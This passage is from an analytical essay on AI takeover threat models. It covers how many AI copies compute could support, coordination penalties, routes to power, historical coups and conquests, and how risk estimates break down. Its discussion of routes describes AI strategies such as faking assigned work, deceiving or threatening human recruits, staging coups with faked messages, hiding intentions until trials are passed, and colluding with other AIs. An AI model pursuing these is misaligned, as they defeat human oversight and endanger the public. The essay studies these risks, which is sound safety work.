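The number of copies that can run also depends on how long their tasks are. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, could produce while running a large open model. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests in which the model has to keep 128,000 tokens in context, as agents on long jobs often do. The lower rate is 43 trillion tokens a day, enough for 5 million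 to 54 million AI workers using tokens at the rate GPT-5 did on the software tasks. The higher rate would support 40 times as many, but AIs that could handle only short requests would have trouble with long tasks such as planning a takeover.

Most of these chips are busy with other work. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is 200 million to 4 billion a second and is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold a year. Copies working on a takeover would have to use computing that customers were paying for, and those customers would notice if their work wasn't done.

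Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This makes a coordinated shutdown easier, because five companies could switch off most of the chips, but an AI that broke into all five could also reach most of them. The laboratories that build the leading models used only a minority of the total when Epoch AI examined this, so any one model has far fewer copies than the world's chips could run.

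### How fast the number could grow

Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the chips' raw computing power rose 2.6 times over one year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster. An estimate of the AI population based only on raw computing power would therefore have missed much of that year's growth.

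Genewein and colleagues calculate that effective compute grows tenfold each year by multiplying three trends. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms triple what the same amount of computing can do. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to run ten billion copies of today's AI for each one running now, which is more than the number of people alive.

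They don't expect the spending trend to last forever. Even without it, they estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster, about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page.

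These trends describe copies of an unchanged model. Developers can also use effective compute for larger models, longer reasoning or research, which leaves less for more copies. A forecast that AI will become both far more capable and ten billion times more numerous over the same decade may count some of the same chips twice.

### The parallelization penalty

Ten thousand people can answer about 10,000 times as many separate customer calls as one person, but they can't design an airplane 10,000 times as fast, because they duplicate work, wait for each other's results and spend much of the day in meetings. The *parallelization penalty* is the output that each worker loses when many share one problem.

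A simple model says that $N$ workers produce as much as

$$N^{\lambda}$$

workers would if none of them got in the others' way. The exponent $\lambda$ is 1 when there is no penalty and falls toward 0 as the penalty gets worse. The table applies two exponents to a round number, to the digital workers that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, and to Karnofsky's population.

| Copies | Equivalent independent workers, λ = 0.8 | Equivalent independent workers, λ = 0.5 |
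|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 316 |
| 7 million | about 300,000 | about 2,600 |
| 300 million | about 6 million | about 17,000 |

With an exponent of 0.5, Karnofsky's copies would do the work of a medium-sized company if they all worked on one problem. The same penalty applies to humans. Thirty thousand experts, the size of group in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, would do the work of only 173. If each copy was as good as an expert, 7 million copies would outproduce them 15 to 1. At 0.8 the ratio would be 78 to 1. The penalty shrinks the larger side's lead but doesn't reverse it, unless the smaller side is much better organized.

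A steep penalty also makes improving each copy more valuable than adding copies. At an exponent of 0.5, doubling a group's output takes either four times as many copies or the same number of copies working twice as productively. Speed helps in the same way. A hundred thousand copies at human speed do the work of 316 people, but 10,000 copies at ten times human speed do the work of 1,000. Running copies faster reduces the total number of tokens chips produce, because that total is highest when they handle many requests together, which Epoch AI notes slows each request down.

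The evidence for any particular exponent is thin. Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) included an exponent of this kind to allow for researchers who duplicate each other's work, but that doesn't establish its size. Samuel Kortum's *Equilibrium R&D and the Patent–R&D Ratio* (1993) reports estimates from 0.1 to 0.6 for how strongly patents respond to research spending. Patents are a poor measure of discovery, since a patent may protect anything from a new class of drug to a slightly different bottle cap. These figures also describe human researchers, who can't share memories.

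For AI, one of the few usable numbers comes from NVIDIA's programming system. Its smaller model scored 291 with one attempt and 461 with 200, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.09. That probably understates what a team could do, because the attempts didn't build on one another, the score could not go above 600, and the last points were the hardest. Genewein and colleagues cite recent studies in which the benefit of adding agents depends on how the agents are organized and how easily the task divides, so there may be no single exponent.

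The power law can also overestimate how much extra workers speed up a project. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that steps that have to happen one after another limit how fast the whole job can be done. If 5% of a project's work is of this kind, no number of workers can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one worker could. With hundreds of millions of copies, the share of the work that can't be divided may matter more than $\lambda$.

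### What copies gain and lose by being alike

A company that wants a hundred more experts has to find them or spend years training them, while an AI developer can train one copy and duplicate it, including everything in its memory. Genewein and colleagues describe how such copies could also pool what they learn directly, by averaging the changes that experience makes to each one's network. If one copy learned how to get a difficult chemical reaction to work, a million others could have the skill soon afterward. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a record of someone else's decisions doesn't always teach a learner how to make good ones.

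Copies should also find it easier to communicate than people do. Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a group of $n$ people has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs who may need to talk. For 100,000 workers that is about five billion pairs, and human organizations cope by building hierarchies in which most people talk to only a few others. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee, so an AI organization would need fewer layers of management. These are good reasons to expect copies to combine their abilities better than people do, and after Soares's reply the argument from numbers depends on that. But they are predictions, and nobody has yet shown a million copies working together this way.

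Being alike also has disadvantages. The team formula used earlier, which lifts ten members from 30% each to 97% together, holds only if they fail independently. If every copy fails on the same 70% of problems, even ten million copies will solve only 30%. Real copies fall somewhere in between, as NVIDIA's repeated attempts show, because chance affects each attempt and a developer can give each copy different instructions. Genewein and colleagues note that human groups seem to owe their collective intelligence to both numbers and diversity, and they leave open how far copies of a single model can get without the diversity.

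Shared weaknesses are most dangerous when someone is looking for them. The animated aquarium that confused Claude in a hacking contest would presumably have confused every copy of the same model. A defender who found such a flaw could use it against all of them, at least until one copy noticed and warned the others. A false message that persuades one copy is likely to persuade the rest.

Any large group also has to decide who deals with a problem. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom while another student seemed to have a seizure. Of those who believed they alone could hear it, 85% reported it before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Darley and Latané attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for somebody else.

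Copies of an AI could behave the same way. Their similarity might make the problem worse, because if one copy concludes that another will handle a task, the rest may conclude the same. That would lead to mistakes in a plot as well as in ordinary work. But an obvious remedy is to put one copy in charge of each kind of task, and a capable group could presumably do that without human help.

Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems will coordinate may also fail for copies of one model. Millions of copies may serve customers with conflicting interests, so a copy that bargains hard for its own customer may be working against another copy. Copies that secretly shared a goal would have less reason to conflict, but they would still have to find each other and agree on a plan without anyone noticing.

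### What numbers cannot supply

What people can do depends heavily on what others let them do. Grace points out that a person's power varies enormously with whether they have a job, wages or citizenship, or are the president. An AI has none of these by default. It can't own a factory or appear in court, its owners collect the money it earns, and making three hundred million copies of it doesn't give it any more legal standing.

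An AI's ordinary work also strengthens everyone else. Grace expects companies to sell most of what AI systems produce, just as most households sell their labor instead of building up a private store of technology. If the copies invent a better lock, their customers will own better locks. The copies gain an advantage only from what they keep to themselves, such as a flaw in the lock that nobody else knows about.

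Karnofsky answers in Cold Takes that AI systems could rely on people who have legal standing. These human allies could rent servers and buy land, and the AI could recruit them with money, threats, deception or a promise of good treatment after the takeover. Some purchases might not need an ally, because anyone with an account can rent servers online. Copies might also stay on their developer's machines and fake the work the company expected. A fairly small site could then house a large population of copies, which would go on to make money, recruit more people and develop weapons.

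This is a serious answer, since people commit fraud through shell companies every day. But it makes the takeover depend on persuading and deceiving people, and having many copies helps less with that than with research. Each recruit also adds a risk of exposure. If each had a 1% chance of reporting the AI, a plan that needed 300 recruits would stay secret only about 5% of the time. An AI that chose its recruits well or never told them what it was would do better.

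Physical equipment is a further limit. With 10,000 copies, the chemistry AI from the opening example would match the company's 10,000 chemists in number. Each copy is a better chemist than anyone at the company, so the copies should be better at reading, planning and interpreting results if both sides are equally well organized. But if half of a project's time is spent waiting for reactions and tests, even instantaneous thinking can only halve its length. Better planning may shorten it further by reducing the number of experiments. The copies would also have to persuade or pay someone to let them use a laboratory, whereas the company has its own.

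Some knowledge is missing from anything AI has read. Grace gives the example of a factory whose design embodies the work of the people who built it. The owner can use that work without understanding it, and nobody may ever have written it down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from written sources alone, because they needed contact with people who had already made one work.

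Copies would have the same difficulty at first, and a million of them reading the same incomplete paper would be no better off than one. Grace expects they could overcome it by working alongside people or running robots in a real laboratory, if people gave them the chance. Sharing memories would then be a large advantage, because only one copy would have to learn how to build the laser.

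## Which level of superiority each route to power requires

The level of superiority that a takeover requires depends on the route. An AI that tries to build better weapons than the rest of the world has to outdo the rest of the world, while one that gains control of a ministry by doing the paperwork more cheaply than the staff only has to outdo the staff. Grace separates two broad kinds of route. AI might win suddenly, by designing new technology, scheming or improving itself, or it might come to control the future by gradually gathering power and resources.

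Most takeover stories follow one or more of four routes. AI systems could develop better technology than the rest of the world, surpass the field of AI research and then grow stronger, take control of existing institutions with the help of human allies, or be given authority because they are cheaper or better than human staff.

### Out-developing the world's technology

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They discuss a "technology explosion", in which AI speeds up research, and an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build factories that make more robots. A side that kept a century of progress to itself would have an advantage like a modern air force's over the biplanes of 1926.

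To gain such a lead, AI systems would have to outdo every arms maker, university and government laboratory, including the AI those organizations use. That is civilization-level superiority, but only in the fields that matter for war. The lead also depends on how fast everyone else moves. If the AI systems make ten years of progress in each calendar year and everyone else makes eight, the lead after two years is only four years of progress.

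Weapons also have to be manufactured. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) lists three ways an AI could do this: build its own automated factories, take over existing ones, or persuade enough people to do the work. All of these take time, and governments would probably notice large building sites and unusual orders for materials.

Even a monopoly on a decisive weapon may not be enough. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not gain control of the world. Its leaders didn't try to, but they also had few bombs at first and no easy way to occupy the Soviet Union. An AI that was superhuman only at designing technology might still succeed if it invented something quick to build that nobody could counter.

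### Overtaking AI research first

If AI systems can outdo the people who build AI, they don't have to outdo the world's arms makers at the start. A few thousand people at a handful of companies do most of the research on the leading models, far fewer than the 30,000 experts in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. These researchers use AI heavily, so an AI has to surpass them and their tools together, which takes team-level superiority in a single field.

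On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra explains how a small lead in AI could become a large one. The top companies have been within a few months of each other. If AI made AI research ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and every other company's AI systems might be useless as a defense. Cotra is writing about a company gaining too much power, but the same gap would help an AI that escaped the company's control.

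In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, Christiano sees a one in three chance that, if nothing slows development, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Overthrowing one government requires less superiority than defeating humanity, though an AI that overthrew the United States government might soon be able to do both.

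The people best placed to resist are the developer's own staff, who control the chips and decide which systems may train their successors. Slow experiments could also hold the AI back. Competition weakens these defenses. Christiano argues that labs should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal the technology partway through, and the labs could not then slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

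Being the world's best AI researcher doesn't give an AI control over anyone. After using that skill to become much more capable, it would still need another route to power. The low level of superiority needed to start matters mainly because people who wait until an AI can outdo civilization may have missed the best time to stop it.

### Capturing institutions with human allies

AI systems that controlled a state's leaders could use its army, courts and tax office and would not need to build their own. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that AI could threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run large numbers of AI systems. It might also make a deal with a government to protect a site where it could operate. Once the site had enough weapons and human supporters, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. The scale of the threat could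 stay unclear for a long time.

To gain power by influencing people, an AI has to be better at persuasion, deception and planning than the people competing for the same influence and the investigators trying to detect it. An intelligence agency with thousands of staff is a much stronger opponent than the politician the AI is trying to win over, so the AI needs roughly team-level superiority in a few skills.

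People with these skills have existed for thousands of years, and none of them has taken over the world. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* asks why, and whether the same reasons would hold back an AI about as capable as a person. Many people don't want to rule the world. Anyone who tries needs helpers, who take a share of the gains, and when someone becomes too strong, others combine to limit them. An AI that could copy itself would be harder to kill than a dictator, but it would have to compete for every opportunity with people and other AI systems of similar ability.

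A commenter on that post imagined a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping the attempt. The chance of getting past all of them is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about one in 23,000. The commenter added that if someone built a thousand ambitious AIs, one of them might succeed. With independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 4%. Real attempts would affect each other, since a failed one would alert the defenders but could also teach the next AI what to avoid.

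According to another comment, copies of an AI could have an advantage over human plotters because they might not betray one another. Dictators spend much of their effort preventing betrayal, because any general or minister may change sides. If the copies were completely loyal to a shared goal, they could fill the few positions where betrayal would do the most damage, and people could do the rest.

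### Receiving authority

An AI may not need superhuman ability to gain authority by replacing a manager. A company considering the change compares the AI with that manager on both ability and cost, and it might choose an AI that makes slightly worse decisions if it costs a tenth as much.

Cotra thinks security will push governments in the same direction. Police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and software developers now need AI to fix flaws as fast as other people's AI can find them. Auditors may need AI to detect fraud that AI commits. Eventually every military might depend on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries. Each decision to rely on AI could be sensible even if the result was one nobody would have chosen.

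Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect institutions to be more careful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that an AI would have to perform reliably in less important work long before anyone gave it control over important decisions. Steckler makes a similar case about the US military, which adopts new technology slowly. Some Army cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in nuclear command and control until 2019. But war can greatly speed up adoption. Ukraine had few small military drones when Russia invaded in 2022, but was making more than a million a year by 2024.

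Careful trials would catch an AI that makes mistakes, but perhaps not one that is waiting for a chance to seize power. Karnofsky describes AI systems that mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow, much as revolutionaries avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. Such systems would pass the trials that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, unless the testers could make them believe their chance had come.

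Once people want their authority back, the AI faces opponents, including courts, voters and soldiers. But a ministry that dismissed its experienced staff ten years earlier may no longer know how to do the work, so the AI needs less ability to keep control than it would have needed to seize it. Governments can make this less likely by keeping trained staff and manual controls, and by practicing a return to human management while the AI still cooperates.

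| Route | Whom the AI must surpass | Who resists | What could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-developing the world's technology | All other developers of military technology, with their AI | Armed forces, rival states, suppliers | Slow construction and testing, early detection, similar AI elsewhere |
| Overtaking AI research first | The leading AI researchers and their tools, then the opponents on another route | The developer's staff, rival companies, governments | Limits on chips and access, slow experiments |
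| Capturing institutions with human allies | Rival factions and the investigators looking for plots | Intelligence agencies, courts, disloyal allies | Exposure, divided power, officials who refuse orders |
| Receiving authority | The staff it replaces, on quality or cost | Workers, regulators, voters | Human staff who can take the work back |

Only one route, developing better technology than the rest of the world, requires civilization-level superiority from the start. The other routes require less because they use what people have already built or because humans voluntarily give up some of their strength.

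### Does the AI have to be overwhelmingly smarter?

Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, worries most about what he calls "overwhelming superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than humanity as a whole. People could keep up with it only by changing to a similar degree, perhaps by augmenting their own intelligence or by using weaker, controllable AI to oversee security everywhere on Earth. Arnold expects an overwhelming superintelligence to outthink humanity strategically and to take any small flaw in its goals to an extreme. He thinks everyone would probably die unless its developers had given it goals within a fairly narrow range.

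Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that an AI need not be smarter than humanity to overwhelm it. An AI that is only smarter than any individual might win or lose, depending on how good people's countermeasures are. Suppose two companies run the same AI. One lets it edit the code that trains its successor and never reads its logs, while the other keeps it on isolated machines and has a second model check each action. The AI might escape from the first company but not from the second.

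Arnold regards this dependence on circumstances as a good feature of the word "overwhelming". People can avoid being overwhelmed by not building such an AI or by making civilization more robust. Shlegeris wants separate terms because the remedies differ. He thinks trying to control an AI is basically hopeless at some level of capability. Less capable systems may be controllable, and one of the main reasons to control them is to stop them from building an uncontrollable one. He thinks they could very likely do so within months to years with the resources, but possibly not if their resources were extremely limited.

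Arnold and Shlegeris agree on most of the facts, but their terms lead to different tests of a takeover argument. Showing that no AI will soon outthink all of humanity would answer Arnold's main worry but not Shlegeris's. Another participant in the discussion proposed the term "takeover-capable AI", which has the advantage of leaving open how intelligent the AI must be. Arnold also worries about large numbers of moderately superintelligent systems. Each might be harmless alone, but together they could remain useful while gradually steering events to gain more power.

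Countermeasures can deter an AI from attempting a takeover by lowering its chance of success. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continuing its ordinary work at 60. An attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. Defenses that reduce the chance from 70% to 50% could therefore prevent the attempt, provided the AI knows its odds, although an AI that valued its ordinary work at less than 50 might still try.

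### How much of humanity would resist

Humanity has never fought as a single side. An AI's real opponents are the people who notice what it is doing, agree that it is a threat and manage to act together. If $R$ is humanity's total strength, the strength it can actually use is roughly

$$R_{\text{effective}} = R \times n \times a \times c.$$

Here $n$ is the share of that strength held by people who notice in time, $a$ is the share of those people's strength held by those who agree to fight, and $c$ is the fraction left after losses from poor coordination. If the people who notice hold 60% of humanity's strength, those who agree to fight hold half of that, and poor coordination wastes two-thirds of what they have, the effective opposition is a tenth of humanity's strength. An AI could defeat that opposition while being far weaker than civilization as a whole.

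These fractions can change quickly. Americans were deeply divided about entering the Second World War until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and the next day the House of Representatives voted for war by 388 to 1. An AI that attacked openly would probably unite its opponents in the same way. It would do better to win before they could organize, or to keep its actions ambiguous enough that they kept arguing about whether to respond.

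Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts that people could always act on them in time. He compares an AI uprising to civil wars and revolutions, in which people quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance to act together. The comparison also applies to the defenders, who could organize quickly after a clear warning, so it would matter a great deal whether the first serious attempt failed in public.

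### Defenders with AI of their own

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that, on many important tasks, AI will do much better than people who use technology. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI's progress on ForecastBench casts some doubt on the forecasting prediction. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, capturing institutions will be much harder than Karnofsky suggests.

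Karnofsky considers the more general objection that if many companies and governments have AI, a balance of power will stop any one of them from bringing down civilization. He finds this reasonable for many stories about new weapons. But he says that if AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them, having many companies involved doesn't help. The outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans.

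The share of AI systems an attack needs to succeed depends heavily on what the other AI systems do. Suppose AI systems do 90% of the world's skilled work, people do the other 10%, and strength is proportional to work. If every AI that doesn't join the attack helps the defenders, the attackers need more than half the total strength, or about 56% of all AI. If the other AI systems stay neutral, the attackers only have to be stronger than the people, which takes just over 11% of all AI. Defenders therefore need AI systems that will actively help them, not just ones that decline to join a rebellion.

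Cotra gives a reason to doubt that they would have this help. Companies will probably train the AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries in broadly similar ways, and this training could easily give both a reason to undermine human control. The two systems might then cooperate against both governments even if they had different goals. They would still have to agree on how to divide what they gained, and either could betray the other by reporting the plan. Karnofsky's reply is correct if AI systems unite, but it doesn't show that they would.

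The defenders' AI also has to be good enough. If the best AI could cover the countryside with factories and solar farms within a few years, the second-best could presumably install air filters and secure the power grid in the same time. But surviving a first strike is easier than winning the war that follows. A country could protect its hospitals and power stations from every attack and still lose to an opponent that built robots and drones much faster. Defensive AI a few months behind the best might be enough if progress is slow, but not if a few months matter as much as Cotra describes.

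### Small forces that defeated large ones

Small groups have gained control of large societies without outdoing them at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) describes three examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Between 1510 and 1515, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, ports that gave Portugal power over much of the Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo argues that these men had better technology and more cunning than their opponents, but not by a huge margin, and that they knew little at the start about the places they conquered.

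Disease explains part of the Spanish success. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac and a large part of the population. An earlier epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and led to the civil war that Atahualpa had just won. Afonso's victories are the best evidence that conquest was possible without this help, because no epidemic weakened the cities he attacked. But he captured ports rather than empires, and the Ming navy drove Portuguese ships away when they fought near Guangzhou in 1521.

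The Spaniards also depended heavily on native allies, as the historian Matthew Restall emphasizes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought at Tenochtitlan, and Cortés's few hundred men could not have taken the city without them. This weakens the claim that 500 soldiers defeated an empire, but it strengthens the case that capturing institutions takes less than civilization-level superiority, because Cortés did not have to be stronger than all of Mexico when much of it fought on his side.

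Kokotajlo's three cases are also among the most successful of many expeditions, so they show that a small force can sometimes win, but not how often. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of those who went inland are known to have survived. The Aztecs and Incas had never heard of Spain, whereas people today have argued about AI takeover for decades and can send warnings around the world in seconds.

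Coups may be a closer comparison, since the plotters rarely command most of the army. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is mainly a problem of coordination. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting other soldiers, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters can therefore win by convincing the army that they have already won, which is why they often head for the broadcasting station. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts, of which almost exactly half (227) succeeded.

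By the same logic, a coup that looks strong can fail. The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 included the defense minister and the head of the KGB, but television news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. Officers began to doubt that the coup would succeed, and it collapsed within three days. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose a coup, and most commanders stayed loyal.

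An AI that could imitate a general's voice, block genuine messages and choose the right moment might be very good at staging a coup. It would need to outdo the government's communications staff for a few hours, which is much easier than outdoing the whole country. But commanders who expect convincing fakes may refuse to act until they have met in person. An AI also has no rank, so it would probably need a human leader to rule in its place, who might develop ambitions of his own.

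A coup also captures only one country, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. If an AI attempted coups in all nine at once, and each independently had a 50% chance of success, as coups have had historically, all nine would succeed about once in 500 tries. The AI might not need all nine, but every government that survived would know what had happened to the others.

### From hacking a company to defeating a state

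In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real companies, as Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the year after the book of that name came out. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) puts the number of OpenAI agents in one attack at more than a thousand. A company under attack can lose data and money, but it has no territory to defend and no army, and it can call on the state for help.

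Most of a state's power to use force is offline. Steckler points out that the US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and that people operate most of its equipment, which is usually not connected to the internet. As a company commander, he was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones need people to switch them on or load them onto a launcher, and most have human pilots.

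Steckler's strongest point is that many things have to go wrong together. The military has to hand over enough control, and the AI has to get past physical limits, all while the world is becoming more alert to the danger. He accepts that an AI might overcome any single obstacle but thinks it is unlikely to overcome them all. If there were five independent obstacles and an AI had a 50% chance of overcoming each, it would have about a 3% chance of overcoming all five. But the obstacles are probably related. An AI capable enough to overcome one is more likely to overcome the next, and a war that made generals hand over control quickly would also speed up the building of robot factories.

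Steckler is more convincing about the armed forces of 2026 than about those of 2040. Cotra argues that militaries will come to depend on AI, and replacing helicopters with autonomous aircraft would remove many of the barriers that Steckler describes. Steckler's account is useful because it shows that the number of weapons that can fire without a person nearby is a better indicator of the danger of a military takeover than the number of companies that AI agents have hacked.

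### Who keeps the machines running

An AI also needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, and for now people supply all of them. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* notes that an AI at about human level would not last long if it killed everyone, because it would first have to learn how to keep the power on and repair broken hard drives. Many copies could specialize in different jobs, but they would have to prepare without anyone noticing.

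Chips are the hardest part to replace. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports more than 200 interruptions from faulty graphics chips or their memory during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, a rate of roughly 8% or 9% of the chips per year. Some of these faults need only a restart, but an AI that permanently lost 9% of its chips each year and could not replace them would have about 39% left after ten years. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and each machine has around 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries.

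RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines human extinction, an even more extreme outcome than takeover. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious changes to the climate, and found that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present. AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. The study also concluded that to cause extinction, an AI would need to be able to keep itself running without human maintainers.

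In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist argues that extinction looks harder than many people assume, because a disaster that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. But those survivors could not run a civilization, and an AI that could keep its own machines working would already have taken over. Evidence that extinction is difficult therefore doesn't show that takeover is equally difficult.

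An AI could also rule human workers instead of doing without them. During the German occupation of France in the Second World War, railway workers kept most of the trains running, although some sabotaged them. They could have stopped the trains only by striking together, at great personal risk. Power station and chip factory workers under an AI would have the same kind of leverage, but they would be unlikely to use it if each expected the others to keep working or didn't know the orders came from an AI.

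## How the choice of comparison changes risk estimates

An estimate of the probability of AI takeover averages over futures in which AI reaches different levels. In some, AI outperforms individuals but few groups, so a takeover attempt would almost certainly fail. In others, it outperforms all of humanity combined. Splitting the estimate by level shows how much each level contributes to the total, and how much the total changes when someone confuses one level with another.

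### An invented example

Choose a date, such as 2050. For each level $L$, let $p_L$ be the probability that $L$ is the highest level AI has reached by that date. Let $a_L$ be the probability that AI at that level attempts a takeover, and $s_L$ the probability that the attempt succeeds. Then

$$P(\text{takeover})=\sum_L p_L\,a_L\,s_L.$$

The table uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic, and nobody should quote them as a forecast.

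| Highest level reached | Probability | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02% |
| Team | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Civilization | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.7% |
| Total | 0.9 | | | 3.1% |

In the remaining tenth of futures AI reaches none of the three levels, and the example assumes that it can't take over.

Someone who thinks any AI "smarter than us" would win might use the 0.9 success chance at every level and get 8.1%, more than two and a half times the right answer. Someone who counts only civilization-level AI gets 2.7%, which is close, but only because of these particular inputs. If the probability were 0.05 for civilization-level AI and 0.65 for team-level AI, the total would be 1.1%, and counting only civilization-level AI would miss more than half of it.

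Changing one thing at a time shows which inputs matter most:

| Change to the example | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| Chance of an attempt 0.2 at every level, up from 0.1 | 6.2% |
| Individual-level success 0.1, up from 0.01 | 3.3% |
| Team-level success 0.5, up from 0.1 | 4.7% |
| Civilization-level success 0.5, down from 0.9 | 1.9% |
| Civilization-level probability 0.05 and team-level 0.65 | 1.1% |

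The chance of an attempt multiplies everything, so doubling it doubles the total. Contests and benchmarks provide the least evidence about this input. The probability of reaching civilization level has the next largest effect. Individual-level success hardly matters, since even a tenfold increase adds less than 0.2 percentage points. Most tests of AI against people concern individuals, so the best evidence is about the row that contributes least.

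Team-level success is probably the input most worth arguing about. Someone could reasonably defend 0.1 or 0.5, depending on whether they think AI would have to out-develop the world's armed forces or only capture a few institutions.

### Which AI the published estimates assume

Published estimates usually describe the bad outcome more carefully than the AI that causes it. One of the most explicit is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who gave a probability for each of six claims about the period up to 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones are true:

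1. Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands what power would let it do, and outperforms "the best humans" at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking or persuasion (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Building a version that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that would, but that still looks attractive to use (40%).
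4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage (65%).
5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six claims gives about 5%. His low and high inputs give results from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the six claims.

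The AI in the first claim has only individual-level superiority, and only at some tasks. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low and accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening, even together. The step from beating the best humans to defeating humanity is therefore mostly part of the fifth claim. Carlsmith's probabilities for the other five claims multiply to 12.8%, so a reader who gives the fifth claim 10% gets a total of 1.3%, and one who gives it 90% gets 11.6%. Someone who believes that takeover requires civilization-level superiority can accept Carlsmith's first claim and disagree with the probability given to the fifth.

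Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology. He replies that AI systems can also form groups and use technology, and that a corporation made of people is limited by human abilities in ways that a corporation made of AI would not be. But he lists this among the places where his general picture might mislead.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also push an estimate too low. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra claim tends to shrink the product, and they may forget to raise later probabilities after assuming that earlier claims are true. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith focuses on how people might avoid a catastrophe, when he should focus on how they might reach a state in which one is very unlikely.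 Carlsmith tried a version with three claims and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Splitting an estimate by level avoids part of the problem because the levels are added together, but each row still multiplies three guesses.

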